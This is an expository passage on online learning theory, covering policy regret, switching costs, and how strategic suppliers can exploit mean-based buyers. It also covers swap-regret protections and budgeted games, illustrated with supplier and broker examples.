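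An opponent can also target a particular algorithm. Suppose it runs a copy of EXP3 and sets the loss from each supplier equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose that supplier. Arora, Dekel and Tewari report that EXP3's probabilities then converge to equal values, and the buyer loses a fixed amount per round. A buyer that stayed with one supplier would lose less and less per round, because the opponent's copy of EXP3 would give that supplier a lower and lower probability.

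Real suppliers have little reason to act like the first opponent, since either could win every order by charging 9.99. But the proof shows that a buyer cannot have a general guarantee without some assumption about how long its suppliers remember.

### Limited memory and blocking

The usual assumption is that the opponent has bounded memory, meaning that the surplus in each round depends only on the current order and the $m$ orders before it. A fixed cost of changing supplier fits this with $m=1$. Supplier A does not quite fit, since its price can depend on orders from long ago, but five rounds in a row with the same choice always bring its price to 10 or 5, depending on the choice. The proof for bounded memory requires only that repeating a choice $m$ times removes the effect of earlier orders, so it covers the example with $m=5$.

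Against such opponents, Arora and colleagues give a method that works with any bandit algorithm that has low external regret against adaptive adversaries.

1. Divide the $T$ rounds into blocks of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ larger than $m$.
2. At the start of each block, let the algorithm choose a supplier, and buy from that supplier for the whole block.
3. At the end of the block, give the algorithm the average result as if it came from a single round.

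After the first $m$ rounds of a block, prices no longer depend on anything before the block. They are the prices that a buyer would have faced had it always used this supplier. The algorithm therefore learns mostly from the right prices. If its external regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, with surpluses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the policy regret of the blocked version is at most

$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

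The first term is the algorithm's regret over $T/\tau$ blocks, each counting for $\tau$ rounds. The second allows for $m$ misleading rounds in each block, and the third covers any rounds left over. Longer blocks reduce the second term but increase the first, because the algorithm has fewer blocks to learn from. If $R(J)$ grows as $J^q$, the best block length grows as $T^{(1-q)/(2-q)}$ and the policy regret as $T^{1/(2-q)}$. For EXP3, $q$ is 1/2, so the block length grows as $T^{1/3}$ and the policy regret as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$.

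With two suppliers, a memory of five rounds and a million orders, the standard block length is 47 orders. In the example, where surpluses range from 0 to 5 dollars, the bound is then about 64 cents per order, which is large compared with the benchmark of 2 dollars. A buyer that knows how long suppliers remember can use blocks of 218 orders instead, which lowers the bound to 35 cents. Such a buyer can also leave the first $m$ results of each block out of the average, and then needs only an algorithm that works against oblivious adversaries.

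### Why learning costs more when switching does

Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, prove that regret growing as $T^{2/3}$ is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, when the adversary is oblivious but the buyer pays an extra cost of 1 whenever it changes supplier.

In the proof, all suppliers' losses follow the same random path, except that one supplier's loss is always lower by a small gap $\epsilon$. A buyer that stays with one supplier cannot tell whether that supplier is the better one. It learns about the gap only by switching, and the random movement between rounds makes each comparison noisy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the buyer needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ switches to identify the better supplier. With $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ rounds and a gap of 0.01, that means about 10,000 switches at a cost of 1 each. A buyer that switches less risks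 using the wrong supplier throughout and losing 0.01 in every round, which also adds up to 10,000, or $T^{2/3}$.

In an earlier version of the argument, *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) used an ordinary random walk for the path, but such a walk can go far outside any fixed range. Independent noise would stay in range, but the buyer could then average many rounds with each supplier and switch only a few times. Dekel and colleagues use a walk that takes steps on many time scales, which keeps the losses between 0 and 1 and still forces the buyer to switch often. They also show that some loss sequences make EXP3 switch in nearly a constant share of rounds, so running it without blocks can be expensive if each change of supplier needs new tooling.

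A later result removes the remaining uncertainty about logarithms. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, proves that for large $T$ the best possible regret is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{K^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{\log^{2/3}(2+T/K)}.$$

Simple blocking is worse than this by the logarithmic factor. Gan's algorithm switches suppliers up to four times at random moments within each block. It gives more weight to observations close to a switch, because price movements shared by the suppliers have had less time to obscure the difference between them.

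When switching costs are the only link between rounds, a buyer that can see every supplier's price can again achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$. Posted prices help less when suppliers react in other ways. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, prove a lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms, for opponents that remember one round, even if the buyer sees all the current losses. In their construction, the current losses reflect the quality of the previous choice, so the buyer learns nothing from them about the choices it did not make. A broker with posted prices has a similar difficulty, because those prices reflect only the orders it placed.

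### Better benchmarks than a fixed supplier

In the two-supplier example, blocking meets its own standard, because its policy regret per round goes to zero, but it leaves the buyer worse off than taking the cheapest offer. In a 47-round block with A, starting from a price of 5, the buyer earns 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 dollars and then nothing, an average of 32 cents a round. Buying from B earns 2 dollars every round, so the algorithm settles on B and misses the 3.50 a round that alternating would bring.

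Policy regret reflects this loss only if the benchmark includes alternating sequences. Arora, Dekel and Tewari extend their result to benchmarks that may change supplier a fixed number of times, but the patient buyer changes supplier in every round. In *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, Malik, Li and Singh (2022) define complete policy regret, which compares the buyer with the best of all possible order sequences. They give an even simpler example, in which an option costs nothing unless the buyer also chose it in the previous round. A buyer who alternates between two such options pays nothing, while one who stays with either pays 1 in every round after the first.

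Competing with all sequences is much harder. If losses can change arbitrarily over time, it amounts to predicting coin tosses. Even if suppliers follow a fixed rule, they may offer a discount only after one particular sequence of $m-1$ orders, and a buyer with two suppliers needs on the order of $2^m$ rounds to find it. Malik and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the return from a supplier depends only on how many of the last $m$ orders went to it. With two suppliers and a memory of 30 rounds, the buyer then has to estimate 60 numbers instead of one for each of about a billion possible histories. Without noise, the buyer can measure them all and work out the best sequence. With noise, their algorithm keeps complete policy regret to about $mK\sqrt T$, and no algorithm can do better than about $\sqrt{mKT}$. A supplier that bases its price on last month's order count would fit this model.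 Supplier A fits only roughly, because its price also depends on the sequence of purchases.

Another option is to compare the buyer with rules that react to what has happened, such as "buy from A only at 5 dollars". In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) define a version of policy regret that makes this comparison. They illustrate it with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in a single round, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Two players that start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move earn 0.6 per round, while two that always defect earn 0.2. The cooperating players have high external regret, because defecting would have earned more against the moves their opponent actually made, but their regret per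 round under the new measure goes to zero.

Liu and colleagues prove that such a benchmark is achievable only if the benchmark rule does not change too quickly and neither the rule nor the opponent has perfect memory of the past. Limiting memory to the last $m$ rounds is not enough, because a player can encode older events in its recent moves. Their positive results therefore assume that the influence of old events fades exponentially. Supplier A violates this assumption because the effect of its starting price never fades. If the buyer alternates from a price of 7, the price moves back and forth between 7 and 8 indefinitely, while from 5 it moves between 5 and 6.

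### When the two kinds of regret conflict

A buyer might hope to be safe by keeping both external and policy regret low. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, show that this can be impossible. A slightly modified version of their construction works with two suppliers that treat loyal and disloyal customers differently:

- A customer whose last two orders went to the same supplier pays that supplier 5 dollars.
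- The rival offers this customer a price of 1 dollar.
- A customer whose last two orders went to different suppliers pays 10 dollars to either.

A loyal buyer earns 5 dollars per round. Its external regret is 4 dollars per round, because the rival offers a price of 1 dollar in every round and accepting it would earn 9 dollars. But a buyer that accepts earns nothing in the next round, while two rounds of loyalty earn 10 dollars, so every such switch costs at least 1 dollar. A buyer that follows the pattern A, A, B, B has no external regret but earns only 4.50 dollars per round. More generally, external regret grows in proportion to $T$ if the buyer hardly ever switches, and policy regret grows in proportion to $T$ if the buyer switches in a fixed share of rounds.

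In the original construction, the rival's offer is equivalent to a free item. The pattern A, A, B, B then averages 5 dollars and also has no external regret, so the conflict disappears for that pattern. The argument holds only if the rival's offer is slightly less generous.

The 2018 paper also shows that the conflict cannot arise if both sides run stable low-regret algorithms, because both then have low policy regret too. An algorithm is stable if different observations in the last $m$ rounds would have changed its choices very little on average. EXP3 is stable in this sense. If suppliers set their prices with such an algorithm, a few more or fewer orders hardly affect the next price, so the recorded prices are a good guide to those the buyer would have faced under a slightly different plan.

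Arora and colleagues define policy regret by replacing only the last $m$ orders and keeping the earlier history. A supplier that raises its price gradually over thousands of orders can pass this test, even though a buyer that had ordered elsewhere from the start would have paid much less. Supplier A fails it because a single order moves its price by a dollar.

Low policy regret also narrows down the outcome less than low external regret does. In two-player games, if both players have low external regret, their average play moves towards coarse correlated equilibria, in which neither player gains by switching to a fixed action while the other carries on as before. Low policy regret allows a strictly larger set of outcomes, which Arora and colleagues call policy equilibria.

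### Learning a fixed response rule

The slower rate of $T^{2/3}$ comes from problems in which losses can also change arbitrarily, independently of the buyer. If the suppliers' reactions follow a fixed rule that the buyer can learn, the rate can return to $\sqrt T$. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) proves this for a broad class of games, which resemble Markov decision processes except that a second player also acts and neither player sees the state completely.

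For a broker, an episode could be a month with $H$ orders, and the hidden state could include a supplier's stock and costs. The broker chooses a purchasing rule for each month. The rule can react to prices during the month, so alternating between suppliers counts as a single rule. The benchmark is the best single rule, judged on the prices suppliers would charge after adjusting to it.

The result needs four main assumptions:

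- The suppliers' behavior depends on the buyer's last $m$ rules, in a way that does not itself change over time.
- A small change in the buyer's rule causes only a small change in their behavior.
- What the buyer observes over a few steps is enough to tell different market conditions apart.
- The true market and the true response are among the models that the buyer considers.

Under these and some more technical conditions, the policy regret over $T$ episodes is at most of order

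$$H\sqrt{\bar\beta_T\,d_E\,T}+mH\log T,$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d_E$ measures how complex the set of possible models is, and $\bar\beta_T$ measures the remaining statistical uncertainty. No algorithm can beat the order of $\sqrt{d_E T}$. The proof of this lower bound uses an ordinary stochastic bandit with an opponent that never reacts, so under these assumptions price responses do not worsen the growth rate in $T$.

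The algorithm finds all models that fit the data so far and picks the rule that would earn the most under the most favorable of them. It keeps this rule for $m-1$ episodes while the suppliers adjust, and discards the data from that period. It then continues with the same rule until it reaches an episode limit, which doubles each time, or until new data contradict the model behind the choice. If it followed a fixed schedule instead, it could keep a bad rule for so long that its losses would grow in proportion to $T$.

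Arora also covers suppliers whose memory fades gradually. If the weight of past rules shrinks by 10 percent per episode and the buyer plans for 10,000 episodes, suppliers take about 100 episodes to adjust to each change of rule. Every change is therefore expensive, and a buyer that changes its rule after each order never sees the prices that any one rule eventually leads to.

The guarantee requires a great deal of data. Take a small market with 10 hidden states, 2 suppliers, 6 possible supplier responses, 6 possible observations for the buyer and 2 for the suppliers, and 20 orders per episode. Even if a single observation is enough to tell market conditions apart, Arora's formula for such finite games gives a $d_E$ of around 288,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The regret bound then exceeds the total possible surplus until $T$ passes 288,000 episodes. A router that handled 20 queries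 a minute and treated each minute as an episode would need at least 200 days to get there, and a broker with monthly episodes would need at least 24,000 years. Finding the best rule in such games can also be computationally intractable, even when the buyer knows the market exactly.

The assumptions about suppliers are also restrictive. The first rules out suppliers that are still learning how to respond, or that set low prices for a year to raise them later. The second fails if a supplier offers a discount when the buyer's rule sends it at least half of the buyer's orders, since rules with shares of 49 and 50 percent then lead to different prices. Arora cites a counterexample by Sang and Nguyen-Tang in which policy regret grows in proportion to $T$ without a condition like the second.

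## How one supplier can exploit a buyer that follows past averages

A supplier that knows how a buyer learns can exploit the buyer without reacting to its orders. If the buyer ranks its options by their results so far, the supplier can sell cheaply until it has built up a good record, then overcharge until the high prices have cancelled out that record. The buyer's external regret stays close to zero throughout.

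### Mean-based buyers

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, defined the class of algorithms on which this works. Let $\sigma_{i,t}=\sum_{s=1}^{t}u_{i,s}$ be the total surplus that option $i$ would have delivered in rounds 1 to $t$, including the rounds in which the buyer chose something else. An algorithm is $\gamma$-mean-based if, in every round and for every two options $i$ and $j$,

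$$\sigma_{i,t}<\sigma_{j,t}-\gamma T\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr(I_t=i)\le\gamma.$$

The buyer is mean-based if $\gamma$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. With 10,000 rounds and $\gamma=0.05$, the buyer has at most a 5 percent chance of picking an option that trails another by more than 500.

The simplest mean-based rule always picks the option with the highest total so far. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First-Price Auctions* (2021) lists it alongside $\varepsilon$-greedy, which does the same but picks at random in a small and shrinking share of rounds. Both examples assume that the buyer sees the results of all options. Braverman and colleagues prove that Multiplicative Weights, the version of EXP3 for buyers that see every result, is mean-based. They prove the same for a version of EXP3 that gives every option a minimum probability of $T^{-1/4}$. The plain EXP3 described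 earlier has no such minimum, so this proof does not cover it.

The proven values of $\gamma$ shrink slowly as the number of rounds grows. For Multiplicative Weights with two options and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 0.11. For EXP3, it drops below 1, and so becomes informative, only after more than half a billion rounds. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-based algorithms*, extend the proofs to buyers that do not know $T$ in advance. Their proof covers a version of EXP3 if its exploration rate falls more slowly than $\sqrt{\log t/t}$. A common choice for keeping regret low, $\sqrt{\log t/t}$ itself, just misses this condition. They also show that with bandit feedback $\gamma$ cannot fall faster than about $1/\sqrt t$, because a buyer that stops exploring sooner will not notice when a neglected option improves.

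UCB is not mean-based in this strict sense. Suppose option A returns 0 when UCB picks it and 1 in every other round, while B always returns 0.5. UCB soon settles on B, although A's total return over all rounds is about twice B's. UCB still relies on past averages, however, and a supplier can exploit it in much the same way.

### An early discount and a late surcharge

Suppose the buyer values each unit at 1 dollar and chooses whether to buy in each of 10,000 rounds. The supplier charges nothing for the first 5,000 units and 2 dollars for each unit after that.

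By the halfway point, buying has a running total of 5,000 dollars, and not buying has zero. The total for buying then falls by 1 dollar per round and reaches zero only at the end, so a mean-based buyer keeps buying, except in some of the last rounds, when the totals are nearly equal. It pays about 10,000 dollars for goods worth 10,000 dollars. UCB does slightly better. By a rough calculation, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it buys about 3,700 of the 5,000 overpriced units and ends up with a gain of about 1,200 dollars.

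The mean-based buyer has no external regret, since always buying and never buying would both have earned zero. It has no policy regret against these two benchmarks either, because the supplier fixed its prices in advance. A buyer that had stopped buying at the halfway point would have kept 5,000 dollars, but the benchmarks don't include plans that switch between buying and not buying.

A supplier can also exploit a buyer with a shorter memory. A buyer that counts only the last 100 rounds would stop about 50 rounds into the surcharge. But a supplier that knows this can alternate between 50 free units and 50 units at 1.98 dollars. After the first cycle, any 100 consecutive rounds contain 50 of each, so the buyer's running total is always 1 dollar and it keeps buying. The supplier collects an average of 99 cents per round.

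Braverman and colleagues argue that continuing to pay 2 dollars for something worth 1 is obviously irrational only to someone who knows the supplier's plan. To the buyer, the first overpriced rounds could be a temporary anomaly, and an algorithm that dropped a good supplier after every bad week would do poorly in ordinary markets.

The scheme requires the buyer to judge the supplier by past results. A buyer that sees the 2-dollar price before ordering can refuse. The scheme therefore suits purchases whose true cost or quality becomes clear only afterwards, such as services billed by usage, contracts with variable fees, and goods with hidden defects. A router may have the price per token (the unit in which language models process text) but not the number of tokens a model will use for an answer. The provider could also keep the bill the same and replace the model with a weaker one. The original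 application was search advertising, where advertisers place bids without knowing the minimum price. Braverman and colleagues point to a study of Microsoft's search engine Bing in which most advertisers' bids were consistent with low-regret learning.

The supplier also doesn't need the trick when it knows exactly what a unit is worth to the buyer. A posted price of 99 cents brings in 9,900 dollars, almost as much as the trick does, and works even if the buyer sees the price. The supplier gains from the trick only when the value varies and no single price fits every order.

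### When the value varies

In each round, the value of a unit is drawn at random, with every amount between 0 and 1 dollar equally likely. A broker whose customers pay different amounts for the same bracket might face this situation. The broker knows the value before it buys, but the supplier does not. The example sets the supplier's costs to zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

The supplier's best fixed price is 50 cents, because a higher price would lose too many sales and a lower one would bring in too little on each. At that price, the broker buys half the time and the supplier earns 25 cents per round on average, although the average unit is worth 50 cents.

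Now suppose the supplier gives units away for the first half of the rounds and charges 1 dollar for the rest. The broker runs a separate copy of a mean-based algorithm for each value, a standard way to use such information. A copy for units worth $v$ gains $v$ per purchase in the first half and loses $1-v$ per purchase in the second. If $v$ is at least 50 cents, the copy's total gain stays positive until the end, so it buys throughout. If $v$ is 25 cents, the total reaches zero after two-thirds of the rounds, and the copy stops buying.

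| Supplier's scheme | Supplier, per round | Broker, per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 50 cents | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Free for half the rounds, then 1 dollar | 0.347 | 0.125 | 0.472 |
| Many overlapping options | close to 0.500 | close to 0 | 0.500 |

The second scheme costs the broker no more than the fixed price. A broker with a valuable unit pays 1 dollar half the time, an average of 50 cents. The supplier earns more because it also sells units worth less than 50 cents, which the broker would not have bought at the fixed price. If units cost money to produce, the supplier would make some of these extra sales at a loss and gain less from the scheme.

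### How the supplier takes the full value

Braverman and colleagues prove that, for any small $\varepsilon$, a supplier can collect from a mean-based buyer at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the total value of the units, minus an amount that is negligible per round when $T$ is large. The supplier can do this without ever charging more than 1 dollar, and the same scheme works for every distribution of values.

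The supplier offers many options, such as service plans. Each plan is inactive at first, then free for a while, and costs 1 dollar per unit from then on. When one plan's free period ends, the next plan becomes free. Each free period lasts for a fraction $\delta$ of the rounds left when it begins, where $\delta$ is a small number such as 0.1.

Take 10,000 rounds, $\delta=0.1$ and a buyer to whom a unit is worth 50 cents every time:

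1. Plan 1 is free for the first 1,000 rounds. The buyer uses it and builds up a total of 500 dollars for it.
2. Plan 1 then costs 1 dollar, and its total falls by 50 cents per round. Plan 2 is now free, so its total rises by 50 cents per round.
3. The two totals meet after 500 rounds. Until then the buyer stays with plan 1 and pays 1 dollar each time.
4. The buyer moves to plan 2, which is free for another 400 rounds. Then plan 2 starts to charge, plan 3 becomes free, and the pattern repeats on a slightly smaller scale.

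A buyer with a higher value stays longer with each plan after it starts to charge, because it has built up a larger total during the free period. If a unit is worth $v$, the buyer pays for $v\delta$ of the rounds that were left when the plan's free period began. Summed over $n$ plans, it pays

$$vT\bigl(1-(1-\delta)^n\bigr).$$

With 22 plans, this comes to about 4,500 dollars in the example, or 90 percent of the 5,000 dollars the units are worth. The buyer takes a unit in nearly every round, whatever the unit's value, and pays in proportion to that value, even though the supplier never needs to find out what it is.

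The proof assumes that the buyer almost always picks the plan with the highest total, so $\gamma T$ must be small compared with the length of each stage. The later stages are short, and a buyer that still explores a lot will often pick a free plan while the supplier is charging for another. The theorem therefore describes very long relationships better than short ones.

### A low-regret algorithm that prevents it

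In the scheme with one free period, the broker's copies for low values stop buying earlier than its copies for high values. The copy for units worth 50 cents keeps paying 1 dollar until the end, long after the 25-cent copy has stopped. If the 50-cent copy had imitated the 25-cent copy, it would have kept part of its early gains.

Braverman and colleagues turn this observation into an algorithm:

1. Run one copy of an ordinary low-regret algorithm for each possible value.
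2. Give each copy some extra options besides the real ones. Each extra option means "do what the copy for this lower value would do now".
3. If a copy picks an extra option, look up the other copy's choice and follow it.
4. Credit the result to the extra option, so that the first copy learns whether imitation pays.

A supplier facing this buyer earns at most the revenue from the best fixed price plus a term of order $m\sqrt{\delta_T T}$, where $m$ is the number of possible values and $\delta_T$ is the regret of the underlying algorithm. With the broker whose values are evenly spread, the supplier again earns about 25 cents per round.

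The proof connects learning with honest reporting. If the buyer would not have done better by acting as though its value were lower, then on average it prefers its own purchases and payments, or likes them equally well, compared with those of any copy of itself with a lower value. These averages can therefore serve as a menu for a one-time sale, and a rational buyer choosing from that menu would pay nearly as much as the learning buyer does. Roger Myerson proved that no such menu earns more from a single buyer than the best fixed price, so the supplier in the repeated sale cannot earn more either.

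The protection takes effect slowly. If $\delta_T$ grows as $\sqrt T$, the extra term per round is about $mT^{-1/4}$, ignoring constants. With ten possible values ($m = 10$), this term takes 100 million rounds to fall to 10 cents.

### Buyers that never risk paying more than the value

A simpler precaution is to ignore any option that could charge more than the unit is worth. This rules out the schemes above, which depend on a possible price of 1 dollar. Braverman and colleagues show that the supplier can still earn more than it would from the best fixed price, but usually cannot take the unit's full value.

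In their example, a unit is worth 25 cents to the buyer half the time, 50 cents a quarter of the time and 1 dollar a quarter of the time. The best fixed price earns the supplier 25 cents per round. The supplier instead lets the buyer bid either 25 or 50 cents and charges what the buyer bids. A bid of 50 cents always wins, while a bid of 25 cents wins only after the first third of the rounds.

When the unit is worth 50 cents, the buyer switches to the lower bid as soon as it starts winning. When the unit is worth 1 dollar, the higher bid gains 50 cents per round from the start. The lower bid gains 75 cents per round but starts winning late, so its total catches up only in the last round. The buyer therefore keeps bidding 50 cents, even though the lower bid has been the better choice in every round since it started winning. The supplier earns about 29 cents per round, compared with 33 cents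 if it gives units away for the first half and then charges 1 dollar.

In general, the best scheme of this kind is a minimum price that falls over time. Let value $v_i$ occur with probability $q_i$, let $x_i$ be the share of rounds in which a buyer with that value gets the unit, and let $u_i$ be its average surplus. The supplier's best revenue per round is the solution of

$$\max\ \sum_i q_i(v_ix_i-u_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_i\ge(v_i-v_j)x_j\ \text{ for } v_i>v_j,$$

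with $u_i\ge 0$ and $0\le x_i\le 1$. For a fully rational buyer, the constraint would be $u_i\ge(v_i-v_j)x_j+u_j$, because a buyer with a high value could copy everything that one with a lower value does. A low-regret buyer compares itself only with fixed bids, so the last term is missing and the supplier can leave it less.

How much it helps the buyer to never overbid depends on the distribution of values. Suppose values run from 1 to $H$ dollars and the chance of a value of at least $x$ is $1/x$. The best fixed price earns 1 dollar per round, and the average value grows as $\ln H$. If the buyer never overbids, the most the supplier can earn per round grows only as $\ln\ln H$.

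This result also requires that a higher bid never lowers the buyer's expected payment or chance of getting the unit. Without that condition, the supplier can again take nearly the full value.

### Swap regret

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask the same question about games in general, where one player, the optimizer, knows how the other learns. They compare the optimizer's earnings with the Stackelberg value $V$, the most it could earn per round if it announced a fixed, possibly random, strategy and the other player responded as well as it could. Under mild conditions, the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to $V$ per round against any low-regret learner. It only has to keep playing such a strategy while the learner finds the best response.

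To earn more than $V$, it has to vary its behavior. The following game is theirs, with the optimizer as a supplier and the learner as a buyer. The supplier has two policies and the buyer has three options. Each cell shows the supplier's return, then the buyer's.

| | Option X | Option Y | Option Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Policy 2 | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

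The supplier wants the buyer to choose Z under policy 2. But if it announced policy 2 for more than half the rounds, the buyer would choose Y, so the Stackelberg value is zero. Instead, the supplier uses policy 1 for the first half. The buyer settles on X, and Y builds up a large negative total. The supplier then switches to policy 2. X's total soon falls below zero, and the buyer moves to Z, whose total is zero. Y is now the best choice in every round, but its total recovers only at the very end. The supplier earns 2 per round in the second half, or about 1 per round overall.

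The buyer again has almost no external regret, since no single option has a total much above zero. But if it had replaced Z with Y each time, it would have gained 1 per round for half the game. Swap regret measures this kind of loss:

$$S_T=\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(u_{\pi(I_t),t}-u_{I_t,t}\bigr).$$

The function $\pi$ assigns a replacement to each option, and the maximum is over all such functions. Swap regret can therefore use one replacement for the rounds in which the buyer chose A and a different one for the rounds in which it chose B, whereas external regret uses the same replacement in every round.

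Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret per round goes to zero, the optimizer earns at most $V$ per round, plus an amount that also goes to zero. They group the rounds by the learner's choice. Within each group, that choice must be close to the best response to the optimizer's average behavior in the group, or the learner would have gained by swapping it for another. The optimizer therefore earns no more in any group than it could have earned by announcing that average behavior in advance, which is at most $V$ per round.

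A method by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour turns an ordinary low-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. It runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each option, and each copy learns what the buyer should have done in the rounds when the buyer chose that option.

With only two options, low external regret implies low swap regret, so the early discount earns the supplier no more than a posted price when the value is known. Low swap regret stops the supplier from gaining by manipulation, but it does not lower a monopoly price. The buyer in the discount example has no swap regret and still gains nothing, because a supplier that could commit to a price just below 1 dollar would leave it almost nothing anyway.

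Low swap regret is also necessary for protection across all games. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that if an algorithm has swap regret $R$ on some sequence of returns, there is a game in which an optimizer can earn $VT+R/2$ against it. The game is built around that sequence and gives the optimizer $2^N$ actions if the learner has $N$, so a given market may not resemble it.

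When the buyer has private information, such as a value that changes from round to round, low ordinary swap regret is not enough to protect it. The algorithm with imitation options addresses this by comparing values as well as actions. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that such games require stronger conditions and that, even without private information, the optimizer's advantage can take a very long time to disappear.

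### Whether a buyer should always use such an algorithm

A buyer rarely knows its supplier's costs and aims, so it would like an algorithm that does well whatever they are. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) call an algorithm Pareto-optimal if no other does at least as well against every possible optimizer (here, the supplier) and clearly better against some. In large classes of games, Multiplicative Weights and a broad family of related methods are not Pareto-optimal, and a buyer could replace them without ever losing more than a negligible amount per round. Every algorithm with low swap regret is Pareto-optimal.

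The proof describes an algorithm by its menu, the set of long-run outcomes an optimizer can choose from when playing against it. All algorithms with low swap regret have the same menu, so in the long run a supplier can do equally well against any of them. Every other low-regret algorithm has a menu at least as large.

A larger menu is not always bad for the buyer. Infinitely many other algorithms are also Pareto-optimal. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work on contracts in which both sides earn more when the learner can be manipulated. The supplier may use its influence to reach an outcome that a fixed contract could not. A buyer with a good idea of what its supplier wants could therefore choose an algorithm that allows such outcomes and still keeps regret low if that idea is wrong.

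Suppose the buyer and the supplier both use algorithms with low swap regret. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, find that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes), at least one of them would earn more by committing to its Stackelberg strategy instead.

To do that, the supplier has to know or learn how the buyer responds to different terms. This is sometimes harder to learn with a mean-based buyer, because it reacts to its whole history. Brown and colleagues constructed a family of games in which a supplier with $M$ actions needs a number of rounds exponential in $M$ to learn its best strategy against a particular mean-based buyer. The supplier has to keep each new policy in place long enough to outweigh all the earlier rounds. Against a buyer with low swap regret, a number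 of rounds polynomial in $M$ is enough.

When several learning buyers face one strategic supplier, low swap regret for each buyer no longer guarantees protection. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) construct algorithms that protect the buyers if all the buyers use them together. But they prove that no fast method can combine this protection with low external regret, unless computing Nash equilibria is much easier than computer scientists believe.

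### Buyers with a budget

With a budget, money the broker spends today is not available tomorrow. Suppose a broker has 100 dollars, and units cost 1 dollar each. Each unit is worth 2 dollars in the first half of the year, and either 10 dollars or nothing in the second half. If the broker spends everything early, it may miss a surplus of 900 dollars. If it waits, it may earn no surplus when it could have earned 100 dollars. No buying rule can have low regret against every sequence of this kind, so no rule can guarantee low swap regret either.

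*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) replaces it with two more modest goals. The first is that the optimizer should earn no more than it could by announcing its strategy to a learner that responds as well as the learner's budget allows. If the optimizer also has a budget, the comparison lets it announce a strategy with two phases, since it may gain from spending heavily in one and little in the other. The second is that the learner should have low regret whenever the optimizer sticks to one strategy, possibly randomized, for a long stretch.

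Their algorithm achieves both. The optimizer's total extra earnings are at most of order $\sqrt T$. If the number of stretches is fixed, the learner's regret on each stretch is also at most of order $\sqrt T$. In each round, the learner forecasts the returns and costs of its options and responds to the forecast. It chooses the forecasts so that their errors cancel out over the rounds in which it gave the same response, much as low swap regret requires a good choice within each group of rounds.

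The learner does not need to know the game or see the optimizer's payoffs, but after each round it must see what each option would have returned and cost. A broker that sees only its own invoices lacks this information. The learner must also randomize, because an optimizer can predict a deterministic rule and exploit it in some games.

Fikioris and colleagues also show that reacting quickly to changes is not enough to prevent exploitation. Online gradient ascent, a standard method that adjusts its probabilities a little after each round, has regret of order $\sqrt T$ on every interval of time. Yet in a game with three actions per player, an optimizer that changes its action at the right moments earns about $T/2$ against this method, compared with a Stackelberg value of $T/3 $ over the whole game.

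Simpler rules can be safe in particular markets. Advertisers with budgets often bid a fraction of an ad's value, raising the fraction when they have spent too little and lowering it when they have spent too much. In earlier work, the same three researchers studied this rule in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Under a mild assumption about how values are distributed, the other side gains at most on the order of $T^{2/3}$ over its benchmark.

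### Pricing for a retailer that is still learning

In all these results, the optimizer knows the learner's algorithm or at least its type. *Learning to Price Supply Chain Contracts against a Learning Retailer* (Zhao, Zhu and Haskell, 2022) studies a supplier without this knowledge. The supplier sets a wholesale price in each of $T$ periods, and the retailer decides how much to order before it knows how many customers will come. Neither side knows the distribution of demand at first. The supplier knows the range of possible demand but sees only the retailer's orders.

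A retailer that sells a product for 10 dollars and pays 6 dollars wholesale does best to order a quantity that has a 40 percent chance of covering demand. The retailer has to estimate the distribution of demand from past demand, so the quantity it orders at a given wholesale price changes as it learns. The supplier must track these changes while it looks for a profitable price.

Zhao and colleagues measure the difficulty by a variation budget, which limits the total change in the distribution behind the retailer's orders. They measure each change by the largest gap between the old and new cumulative probabilities. If the retailer weights all past observations equally, the $n$th observation can change the retailer's estimate by at most $1/n$. Over 10,000 periods, these changes add up to less than 10, and most of the total change occurs early.

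The pricing policy, LUNA, builds on an algorithm for bandit problems whose returns change over time. The supplier tries a range of prices, then mostly uses those that did well, and starts again when the orders show that the retailer's behavior has changed too much. The supplier does not need to know the variation budget or the retailer's method. Many standard methods don't work here because a slight change in price can make the supplier's profit jump, but with discrete demand the profit function has a structure that LUNA uses. A second version handles continuous demand by approximation.

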